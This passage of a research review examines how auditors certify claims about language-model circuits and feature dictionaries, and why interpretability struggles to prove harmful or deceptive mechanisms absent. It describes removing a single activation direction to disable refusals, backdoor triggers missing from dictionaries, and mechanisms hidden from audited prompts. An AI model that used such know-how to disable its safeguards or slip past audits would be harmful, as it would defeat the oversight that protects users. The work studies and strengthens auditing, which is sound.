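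If D* is zero, some rival produces the same results as the true mechanism, or there are rivals whose results are arbitrarily close to those of the true mechanism. A certificate depends only on the results, so it must assert the claim as often, or almost as often, under the true mechanism as under such a rival. Since it may assert the claim at most 5% of the time under any rival, it also asserts the claim at most 5% of the time when the claim is true, however many trials the auditor runs.

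Suppose D* is positive and a certificate must assert the claim with probability 1 under the true mechanism, but with probability at most α under the rival. Separating these probabilities takes at least ln(1/α) units of evidence on average, and each trial supplies at most D*, so the auditor needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. The team proves that an auditor with no prior knowledge of the mechanism can approach this minimum as α shrinks, by estimating the mechanism during the audit and moving trials to the most informative experiments.

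A related bound applies when the number of trials is fixed. With B trials, the probability of obtaining a certificate is at most (B·D* + ln 2)/ln(1/α). For a set with a success rate of 91%, the probability with 1,000 trials is at most 42%.

Sampled prompts cannot certify that a network never fails, because rival networks can fail arbitrarily rarely, which makes D* zero. If the auditor only tries to show that the failure rate is below p, D* is −ln(1 − p), or roughly p, which gives the 3/p rule again.

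### Two systems with the same behaviour

According to the team, three things determine D*: access (what the auditor can observe and change), geometry (how the claimed quantity varies between similar mechanisms), and logic (the form of the claim).

Two small systems of noisy on-off units were built to isolate the effect of access. The first is a network with loops, in which each of four units computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, and is correct between 78% and 85% of the time. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it correctly about 70% of the time. In both systems, the auditor sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later.

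In the network with loops, the first unit's starting value reaches the output by three routes, and every other unit's starting value reaches it by two. Two copies of the same value don't change whether a count is odd or even, so apart from noise, only the first unit's value affects the output. In the chain, that value passes through two copying steps. The team chose the reliabilities so that the output matches the input 57.8% of the time in both systems.

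The claim concerns integrated information, which measures how much of a system's causal structure would be lost by cutting it into parts, and which one disputed theory identifies with consciousness. The network with loops has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has zero. D* is zero for an auditor who can only set the input and read the output at this delay, so no number of trials can certify that the network with loops has any. An auditor who also records one interior unit reaches odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduces this to about four.

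Two systems can therefore produce the identical behavioural records that Seth and Sankarapu warned of, even if neither was trained to deceive. But their records match only at the chosen delay, since the systems behave differently from each other after one step and after three.

Partial access to the inside can be just as uninformative. If the auditor can record only three of the four units in the looped network, mechanisms with anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits of integrated information can produce identical one-step recordings. In a five-unit version with two hidden units, even longer recordings of the other three could not distinguish certain mechanisms, but setting one of the hidden units once did. An auditor who reaches this kind of limit needs a different experiment because more trials of the same one won't help.

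### Circuits that change while accuracy does not

A small change in a network can change its circuit size abruptly. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the success rate of a pair of heads falls from 90.1% to 89.9%. If no other pair reaches the threshold, the circuit size rises from two to at least three. Near such a jump, D* is approximately Δ²/(2τ(1 − τ)), where τ is the threshold and Δ is the gap between the threshold and the success rate of the best set. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of interventions needed, and the auditor cannot tell from the circuit size how small the gap is.

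The team compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from each other only in their random training seed. All six choose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. In GPT-2 small, the best set of three heads succeeds 90.5% of the time, and certifying that three heads are enough took a median of 94,000 interventions. In one of the other models, a pair of heads succeeds 97.5% of the time, and certifying that two are enough took 391 interventions.

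The team could study how circuits develop in Pythia-160m, a small language model, because its developers released copies saved throughout ten training runs with different random seeds. At the end of training, all ten versions are between 91% and 99% accurate on the names task. A single head carries the answer in two versions, while four versions need two heads and three need three. In the remaining version, no pair is enough, and the smallest set the team's search found has five heads.

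The team followed that last version most closely. From step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, its accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest working set found changed size twelve times, ranging from one head to five. The minimum work needed for a certificate varied by a factor of 38. The sizes above two depend on the quality of the search, but seven of the twelve changes were between one head and more than one, and the team checked exhaustively whether one head was enough.

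A certificate for a circuit therefore applies only to the exact version of the model that the auditor tested. A developer who trains the model further cannot rely on the old certificate, even if accuracy tests show no difference.

It is also hard to plan how much work certifying many claims will take. Among 1,199 true claims about the ten runs, the 1% that needed the most work accounted for 54% of the total minimum work. In theory, quadrupling the work allowed per claim can at best halve the share of claims that remain uncertified.

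### One working set is enough

"At most three heads suffice" is an existential claim, so one working set proves it. This keeps the number of trials low even if the auditor starts with many candidates. An auditor with 470 candidate sets can divide the stake of 1 equally among them and certify the claim when the total reaches 20. Bad candidates can lose only their own shares, so one working set can still bring the total to 20. It has to multiply its share by up to 9,400, compared with 20 if it were the only candidate. This takes about three times as many trials, because ln 9,400 is about 9 and ln 20 is about 3.

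A more obvious method multiplies the evidence from all the candidates together, but each bad candidate lowers the product. On the same data from the six GPT-2 models, this method needed between 5 and 143 times as many interventions.

Larger models have far too many sets of heads to list. The team therefore lets a search program propose candidates by any method, and gives the first proposal half of the stake, the second a sixth, and the jth a share of 1/(j(j + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 1. Only trials made after a proposal count as evidence for it, so a lucky fit to earlier data doesn't help. The sixth proposal's share is 1/42, which adds ln 42, or about 3.7, to the evidence it needs. If 10^26 possible sets had equal shares, each would need about 60 more.

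### Live audits of seven language models

The team tested this procedure on seven models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families, ranging from 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. Besides the names task, they used questions about capital cities and multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. They audited 16 combinations of model and task, and in each the model preferred the right answer to the alternative on at least 98% of prompts.

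For each combination, a program first searched for small sets of heads that carry the answer, then estimated their success rates in a pilot study. The search and pilot together took 8 million interventions. Before starting the live audit, the team recorded in a file the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted number of interventions for each certificate. Every trial in the audit used a newly drawn prompt pair.

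The live audits certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim and 335,000 in total. In 89% of cases, the number of interventions fell within the range the team had predicted with 80% confidence, and the median number was three times the theoretical minimum. When the team tested the certified sets on another sample of prompts, they all exceeded their thresholds again.

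The theory would lead us to expect all three failures. Each involved a threshold of 98% in the smallest model, where the most-tested sets had measured success rates between 98.04% and 98.10%. Even at a true rate of 98.1%, certification requires a minimum of more than 100,000 trials, and the team had set a limit of 200,000 per claim.

Finding the circuits, through the search and pilot, took about 24 times as many interventions as certifying them. The guarantee doesn't depend on that earlier work. A poor search might fail to find a working set, or find one that takes more interventions to certify, but the probability of a false certificate would still be at most 5%.

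### Ruling out every smaller set

To certify that no smaller set suffices, the auditor has to rule out every smaller set. This takes many tests because there are many sets, though each one can usually be ruled out with only a few. A set with a success rate of 90% or more would fail on two random prompt pairs in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to rule it out at the 5% level.

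| Model and task | Heads in the model | Certified circuit size at 90% | Interventions to certify the upper limit | To rule out every single head | To rule out every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, capitals | 336 | 3 | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, capitals | 336 | 2 | 132 | 800 | not needed |
| Qwen2.5 3B, capitals | 576 | 3 | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |
| SmolLM2 360M, capitals | 480 | 3 to 5 | 14,093 | 960 | 230,944 |
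| Qwen2.5 7B, names | 784 | 2 to 7 | 777 | 1,568 | not attempted |

The auditor does not have to adjust the error level for the number of sets tested. If the universal claim is false, at least one set reaches the threshold, and the auditor can make the false claim only after wrongly ruling out that set. The probability of wrongly ruling it out is at most 5%, no matter how many other sets are on the list.

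The team certified all 118 universal claims they tried. In six of the 16 combinations, the upper and lower limits met and gave an exact circuit size. But each exact size depends on two or three certificates, so the total probability of error could be as high as 10% or 15%.

Checking sets larger than pairs quickly becomes impractical. Qwen2.5 3B has 576 heads, which form about 31.7 million sets of three. Ruling them all out would take at least 63 million interventions, at two per set. For circuits of about 100 neurons, like the one for verb agreement, no auditor could check every set one by one. This matters for safety because, to show that a model contains no harmful circuit, an auditor must rule out every possible one.

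### Removing a model's refusals

The team also audited how models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal often depends on a single direction in a model's activations. The team turned this into the existential claim that there is a direction whose removal makes the model answer more than 90% of harmful requests.

Certifying this claim took between 120 and 200 live interventions in the five models that normally refuse most harmful requests. Removing the direction reduced the share of harmful test requests these models refused from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction of this kind made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests.

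The test counted an answer as a refusal if a standard refusal phrase appeared near the beginning, so it did not measure whether the other answers would have helped anyone do harm. It does show that refusal in these models has a single point of failure, which an auditor could not have learned from how often they refuse. Establishing that no small change to a model's activations would disable refusal requires ruling out every such change, and nobody has a complete list of the changes to test.

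### Estimates from 100 prompts

Researchers more commonly estimate each candidate's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept any candidate whose estimate exceeds the threshold. A candidate with a true success rate of 89% will score above 90% on about a third of batches of 100 prompts. When there are hundreds of candidates, the chance that at least one passes by luck can be much higher.

The team measured how often this leads to false claims. In the six GPT-2 models, they made the claim false by setting the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's success rate. Estimates from 100 prompts still supported the claim 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts 16% of the time. None of the 3,600 certificate audits of such claims in these models certified one.

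The ten Pythia runs gave similar results on a wider range of false claims. Estimates from 100 prompts supported 12% of these claims, and 38% of those that were false by no more than two percentage points. With 2,000 prompts, these figures fell to 3.1% and 15%. The search program's own estimates, which a researcher would normally report, supported 151 of the 855 false claims. Of 171,000 audits of the same claims, 163 (0.1%) produced a false certificate.

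These comparisons focus on claims that are nearly true, where any estimate is most likely to mislead. If the best set falls far short of the threshold, 100 prompts may well be enough to show it. But an auditor who has only the estimate does not know whether the claim is nearly true or far from it.

### What the certificates leave open

Each certificate covers only the prompts that the auditor's program can generate. For the names task, the program fills 12 sentence templates with 149 names and a few places and objects. For capital cities, it can produce only about 26,000 different prompt pairs, so an auditor could run them all and calculate the exact success rate of a given set. The guarantee does not cover questions about capital cities asked in a longer conversation or in another language.

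Asiaee makes this limitation explicit by writing every score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. In one example, the auditor swaps randomly chosen internal variables between two runs. If each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped, a certificate covers only whether the explanation survives mild changes, not the much more severe changes made at 50%.

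The error bound holds against a dishonest developer under the usual conditions that the developer cannot predict the sample and the model stays unchanged. But a developer who knows only the general form of the prompts may be able to obtain a misleading certificate. A model could use one mechanism for short sentences about two people and another for everything else, and a certificate for the first mechanism would be correct but would not cover the second.

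The tasks are also much simpler than the behaviour that worries safety researchers. Each has a one-word or one-letter answer, and the test only checks which of two answers the model gives the higher probability. For one model on one task, the right letter was more likely than the alternative on 98% of prompts, but it was the most likely next output on only 7%. The circuit audits also changed only attention heads at the last position in the prompt, leaving out the neurons and all earlier positions. The same certificates would work with features as candidates if the auditor had a list of them.

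Even within a task, finding a working circuit does not rule out other ways the model could produce the answer. If no pair of heads works, several different sets of three still might. A harmful mechanism that is inactive on the sampled prompts would not affect any of the counts, so every certificate could be correct for a model that contains one. A threshold of 90% allows failures on up to a tenth of prompts, which is far too many for a safety property.

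### Guidelines for auditing circuits

Even a correct error bound is of little use if the experiment measures the wrong thing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for shared guidelines that would help an outside auditor catch such mistakes. As one reason, it cites two contradictory explanations that Wu et al. examined, both of which turned out to be partly right.

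They illustrate the idea with an imaginary audit of a model that looks for signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. A study measures how much each component raises the probability of the label "urgent" and claims to have found the components responsible. The auditors reproduce the results and find no fault with the prompts. They then compare the model's score for "urgent" with its score for "not urgent". Several of the supposedly important components have almost no effect on the difference, or reduce it, so the auditors reject the study's conclusion. Collecting more data with the original measure would not have revealed the problem.

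Lan and colleagues suggest four criteria for a circuit, which go well beyond what the team's certificates cover.

| Criterion | What it requires | What the certificates for attention heads establish |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour preservation | The model still does the task when its computation goes through the circuit | Not tested, because the other heads keep working |
| Localization | Changing the circuit produces the effect, and changing the rest of the model does not | The circuit produces the effect; other heads are ruled out only singly or in pairs |
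| Minimality | The circuit has no unnecessary components | No smaller set works, if the auditor has ruled out all of them |
| Robustness to new inputs | The explanation still holds for other kinds of input | Nothing beyond the prompts that the program generates |

Networks may contain backup pathways that take over when a researcher disables part of a circuit. Removing one component at a time can then make an important component look unnecessary. Testing many combinations of components can help avoid this mistake.

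The criteria do not specify sample sizes or error rates. Meeting all four justifies more confidence in an explanation but does not certify it. Lan and colleagues present the criteria as examples for other researchers to debate and improve, and want guidelines to set minimum requirements, not to prove that a study is right. They propose an online platform where researchers would develop the guidelines together, but have not yet tested this proposal. They also do not claim to know how to apply such checks to the largest models, for which exhaustive testing would take too many resources.

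## Feature dictionaries and whether they list everything

An auditor can rule out every single attention head because the model's file contains a complete list of heads. There is no such file for features, and the lists that researchers learn from activations may be incomplete. Checking every entry on a list that contains 60% of the features is no better than inspecting a random 60% of them. If a single harmful feature is as likely to be listed as any other, the check misses it 40% of the time.

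### How a layer stores more features than it has neurons

Features are hard to list because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to check completely. In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one number. If the features have strengths x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, the network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and recover the strengths as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, the recovered values are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. When both are present with strength 0.8, h is 0, so both recovered values are wrongly 0. But if each feature independently appears on 1% of inputs, both appear together on only one input in 10,000.

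Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress artificial features and rebuild them. When the features were common, a network with room for two numbers kept only the two most important of five features. When the features were rare, networks stored more of them than they had room for, starting with opposite pairs like the one above. The features' directions were then no longer all at right angles, so one active feature made others look slightly active. The ReLU rule filtered out much of this interference. Networks could also calculate with features stored this way. One network with 40 neurons learned to compute absolute values, which normally takes two neurons per feature. That would limit the network to 20 features, but it handled more when the features were rare enough.

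A result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals from few measurements, suggests how long the list of features could be. If each of n features is present with probability p, a layer needs on the order of n·p·ln(1/p) numbers to store them. Ignoring the constant factor, a layer of 10,000 numbers could hold up to about 700 million features that each appear once in a million inputs, and the limit rises as features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues caution that the connection between this result and their networks is not entirely straightforward.

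### The hope of checking every feature

Elhage and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted a way to show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. They thought the most promising tool would be a complete list of the model's features, which would provide "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". An auditor with such a list could make claims about all of the features, including ones nobody had thought to look for. This idea is known as enumerative safety.

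Elhage and colleagues had in mind the claim that none of a model's features for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. They did not expect a safe model to have no feature for deception, because any model that understands stories about liars probably needs one. Proving the claim requires a complete list of features and a way to rule out every harmful connection between them. They also argued that listing the features for one narrow kind of input would not be enough, since a safety claim has to hold for all inputs.

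"Toy Models of Superposition" described three ways to get a complete list of a model's features: train the model without superposition, learn the features of an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. Anthropic's interpretability team concentrated on the second.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another model's activations. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used has two layers. The first, called the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths fᵢ(x), nearly all of them zero. The second, the decoder, has a direction dᵢ for each feature, and rebuilds the activation by adding up these directions in proportion to their strengths:

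x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts both layers to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of features, a problem called shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with true strength a, and its direction has length 1. If the autoencoder assigns the feature strength f, the quantity (a − f)² + λf is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so the assigned strength is too low by λ/2, and the autoencoder misses the feature completely if a is below λ/2. Templeton and colleagues consider shrinkage a serious problem. Some newer designs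 avoid it by fixing the number of active features instead of penalising their strength.

The penalty can also stop an entry from responding to a feature that is present. Suppose feature B appears only when feature A does, as "suspension bridge" appears only with "bridge", and both have strength 1 and directions at right angles. When both are present, separate entries for A and B incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single entry for the combination has length √2 and incurs only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an entry for "A with B", and the entry for A no longer responds when B is present. An auditor relying on A's entry would then wrongly conclude that A is absent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always appear together, no method that only learns to rebuild activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

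The number of entries in a feature dictionary does not show how many features the model has. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, while the number of features remains unknown.

### The dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They built them from activations in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, halfway through the model. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were useless because they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

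| Entries in the dictionary | Share never active | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the dictionary did not capture up to 35% of the variance in a single layer.

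Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts had a feature, using between 100 and 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts nearly always had one, and rare concepts usually did not. A concept's chance of having a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of features in use, which is roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. Training probably favors common concepts because a feature improves the rebuilt activations only when its concept appears.

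By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion entries in use to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. For a layer of 10,000 numbers, each entry has about 20,000 weights, so the dictionary for that layer alone would have 20 trillion weights. The text needed to train it would probably grow in proportion to the number of entries.

This is a particular problem for safety, which *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes as a "low-frequency concept domain". The phrase that triggers a backdoor might never appear in the text used to train a dictionary. For Claude 3 Sonnet, that text contained no conversations in the format people use with the model. *Safe-SAIL* adds that explaining features in detail is prohibitively expensive.

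Templeton and colleagues tested the completeness of their feature dictionaries by looking for features for the London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough, so it must have stored them somehow. For each borough, they ran the model on a prompt that mentioned it, took the five most active features, had Claude describe what each responds to, and asked a person whether any description specifically indicated the borough. They found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. The true coverage may be higher, since the right feature could have ranked below the top five or had a poor description. The model may also represent some boroughs by combining more general features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. An auditor looking for a harmful concept would face the same difficulty, because the model can represent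 the concept without a dedicated feature.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature. They had no estimate of the total and did not know how they would recognise a complete list. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model.

When the researchers changed the strength of a feature they had found, the model's behaviour often changed in the way the feature's description suggested. When a feature was strongly active, its concept was almost always present in the examples they studied. But they found it difficult to measure how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present. An auditor who wants to show that something is absent needs to know this reliability, because it determines how often an inspection misses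 a harmful feature that is on the list.

Dictionaries are therefore better suited to proving that something exists. Peng, Movva and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially powerful for discovering new ones. Finding one unexpected, harmful feature would help an auditor even if the dictionary left out most of the others.

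### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Researchers normally judge a dictionary by how accurately it rebuilds the activations. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested whether accurate dictionaries contain the right features by training 200 sparse autoencoders on artificial data made from known features. The autoencoders rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features. The best match for a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 (an angle of 46° to 60°), below the 0.95 (about 18°) that Plascencia required to count a feature as recovered. About ten times too many entries were also active at once. The experiment covered ten of 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings may work better.

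Results from trained networks support the same conclusion. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 dictionaries of a model that analyses images of the sky. Each contained a direction that changed the model's output more than a random direction did, but some worked much better than others, and reconstruction accuracy did not indicate which ones. One dictionary left 3.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with the 35% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

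Other researchers have found that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, and automatic descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained networks. A convincing description therefore does not show that the model learned the concept.

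### When a paraphrase changes the features

An auditor who reads features is inspecting an approximation of the model, and that approximation may stop matching the model when a prompt is reworded. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five open models using sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Transcoders rebuild a layer's output from its input, whereas sparse autoencoders rebuild the activation they receive. In one example, the most active features for a request about cultivating a pathogen concerned pathogens. After a small change in wording, they concerned workplace culture. An auditor who relied on these features would have blocked the first request and allowed the reworded one.

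Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after three kinds of paraphrase. The mildest replaced one word with a synonym, and the next replaced every content word before the prediction target. In the strongest, a language model rewrote the sentence. They reported the overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. The table converts this into the approximate number of features shared out of 20.

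| Model and stand-in | One synonym | All synonyms | Rewritten | Rewritten, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 11 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 18 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 18 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 15 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 16 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 16 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 16 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
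| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 16 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 13 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The first three columns of numbers are averages over layers. GPT-2's autoencoder is clearly the worst, and most of the others kept at least about half of their top features even when the whole sentence changed. But these results cover only the paraphrases the researchers found, and others might change the features more.

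The most active features are also not necessarily the ones that matter most. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for Bryant's team and for California were among the five whose removal most affected the answer, but they ranked only 70th and 97th by activity in the prompt. An auditor who read only the 20 most active features would have missed both.

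#### Certifying the gap between stand-in and model

The features may change because the model itself treats the new sentence differently, so a change does not show that the stand-in is at fault. Ladner and Althoff therefore used a verifier to bound the difference between the stand-in's output and the model's. Using a method like the siamese encoding of Hadad and colleagues, the verifier tries to prove that every number in the stand-in's output is within δ of the model's for any activation in a continuous region. An attack searches for large differences, and δ cannot be smaller than the largest one it finds.

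Ladner and Althoff certified a δ below 1 for the autoencoder on GPT-2's first layer. That is not negligible, because paraphrasing the input changed the model's own activations by a similar amount. The gap grew in later layers, to a size that they think arguably rules out meaningful interpretation. The attacks also produced larger gaps there, so the growth was not only due to a weakness of the verifier. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than autoencoders, as expected, because they have to imitate a calculation rather than reproduce their input.

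Like any verifier's proof, the bound has no probability of error and holds even against an attacker. However, Ladner and Althoff built the region for each layer by joining up the activations from sampled paraphrases, so a paraphrase outside the sample could produce an activation outside the region. To cover the whole model, the verifier would have to show that every possible output of one block of layers lies within the region certified for the next block. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the region is still about five times too small.

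Ladner and Althoff made the stand-in much more accurate by retraining GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder to keep its worst-case error small across the whole region. The certified gap fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14. But the verifier could still guarantee only that at least 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. The real number may be higher.

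Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 itself is probably responsible for much of this instability, since it changes its next-word prediction on 21% of the mildest paraphrases. A faithful stand-in for an unstable model should have unstable features. The certified gap is therefore the better test of the stand-in, because the overlap in features tests the stand-in and the model together.

They also point out that a faithful stand-in may be incomplete, because a dictionary with too few entries might never represent an unsafe feature. A certified gap only loosely limits how strong an unlisted feature can be. GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers, and a feature spread evenly across all of them could have a strength of √768, or about 28, without changing any number by more than 1.

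### When finding nothing is evidence of absence

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) sets out exactly when an instrument can show that a model lacks something. The instrument could be a feature dictionary or a probe, both of which Anthropic has used in pre-release audits. It takes the model's activations and returns a reading. If two inputs give different readings, their activations must differ, so the model distinguishes between them. If they give the same reading, the model may still distinguish between them, because the instrument can return the same reading for different activations.

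Suppose a layer has two features, with strengths 3 and 1 on one input and 3 and 5 on another, but the dictionary lists only the first feature. Its reading is 3 for both inputs. If the second feature is the harmful one, taking more readings from this dictionary will never reveal it. Mahran concludes that an instrument can certify that a distinction is present, but can certify that it is absent only where the instrument preserves all the information in the activations.

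The proof takes one line, and its conclusion is hard to dispute. In practice, an auditor who claims that something is absent must first show that the instrument loses no information. A dictionary that leaves a third of the variance unexplained clearly fails this test. A complete record of the activations would pass, but it consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

The requirement is also stricter than most audits need. Mahran notes that a system able to copy its input can tell all inputs apart, regardless of what it understands. By this standard a language model makes almost every distinction, but a distinction matters for safety only if it affects what the model does. An auditor could aim for the weaker claim that anything the instrument misses has too little effect to cause harm. A certified gap like Ladner and Althoff's is a first step towards such a claim, but the gap would have to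 be much smaller and extend through the rest of the model.

Combining instruments also helps. Mahran proves that adding an instrument improves the audit exactly when it distinguishes two inputs that none of the others can. Since sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, several together should miss fewer features than one. Their overlap also gives a rough estimate of coverage. If a second dictionary contains 70% of the features in the first, it probably contains about 70% of the features that dictionaries tend to find. But dictionaries all tend to be more likely to include common concepts, so the estimate would be far too high for rare ones.

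### Using neurons instead

Some researchers reply that an auditor should not use learned dictionaries. Neurons form a finite list that covers their layers completely, and the auditor can inspect them directly instead of relying on a stand-in for the model. The usual objection is that a behaviour is spread over too many neurons for them to be useful, but Arora and colleagues found that this depends on where one measures. Earlier comparisons used a layer's outputs, which mix its neurons' activations together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, circuits were about 100 times smaller.

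They also switched to a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect, which needs one calculation instead of ten. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, about 200 neurons then gave a nearly perfect circuit for subject–verb agreement. The circuit reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb form when all other neurons were held at their average values, and removing the circuit destroyed that preference. Circuits made of dictionary features were no smaller.

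Arora and colleagues also studied how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They identified 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 formed six groups with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

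These circuits are still too large for a person to understand easily. A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, and recovering just over 80% of the model's behaviour on the verb task took about 100,000 of them. The tests used 40 new sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, enough to show that the circuit works on typical examples but not that it always works.

A complete list also does not help an auditor recognise what is on it, because many neurons are polysemantic. If harm requires two neurons together, the auditor has to check pairs. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs. Ruling out a pair of attention heads takes at least two interventions. At that rate, checking every pair of neurons would take about 210 billion interventions.

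### Training models to have small circuits

OpenAI tried the first approach that Elhage and colleagues had suggested, which is to change the model itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

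For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task while everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels through which layers read and write) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

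Understanding a circuit in such detail can reveal faults that testing on ordinary examples would miss, even if the explanation comes with no guarantee. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average and that an unmatched bracket in a comment would raise it. Both made the model close lists incorrectly. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

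The explanations are still not completely faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding the rest of the model at its average value is an imperfect test, and some nodes have other meanings outside the task. Their account of the circuit for nested lists also leaves out 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 connections, while the parts it explains have 283 connections. They concluded that this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task, which an auditor searching for an unknown harmful circuit would not have.

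The main obstacle is the amount of computing power and researchers' time required. Training and running weight-sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers have not managed to keep the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they explained by hand took about a day of a researcher's time. At nine connections a day, one person would need more than 4,000 years to inspect a model with 10 million connections, so any complete inspection would have to be automated.

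Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing model by training a weight-sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder, so the explanation again depends on an approximate stand-in. To reduce the computation needed, they suggest training such a stand-in only on a narrow subject such as deception or refusal, but its explanations might not hold outside that subject.

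## What was inspected in Anthropic's Claude Mythos models

Before releasing a new model, Anthropic's researchers look inside it for signs of a short list of worrying concepts, such as deception, rather than trying to list every feature. They report the results in a system card, a document that developers publish with a model to describe their tests. The cards for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Mythos 5 (June) and Mythos 5.2 (November) cover some of the most capable models Anthropic has built. Between April and June, Anthropic went from sampling the records of a model's training to monitoring most of them. Its conclusions are still judgements of likelihood, and it gives no bound on how often such an audit would pass a dangerous model.

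### One layer of Mythos Preview

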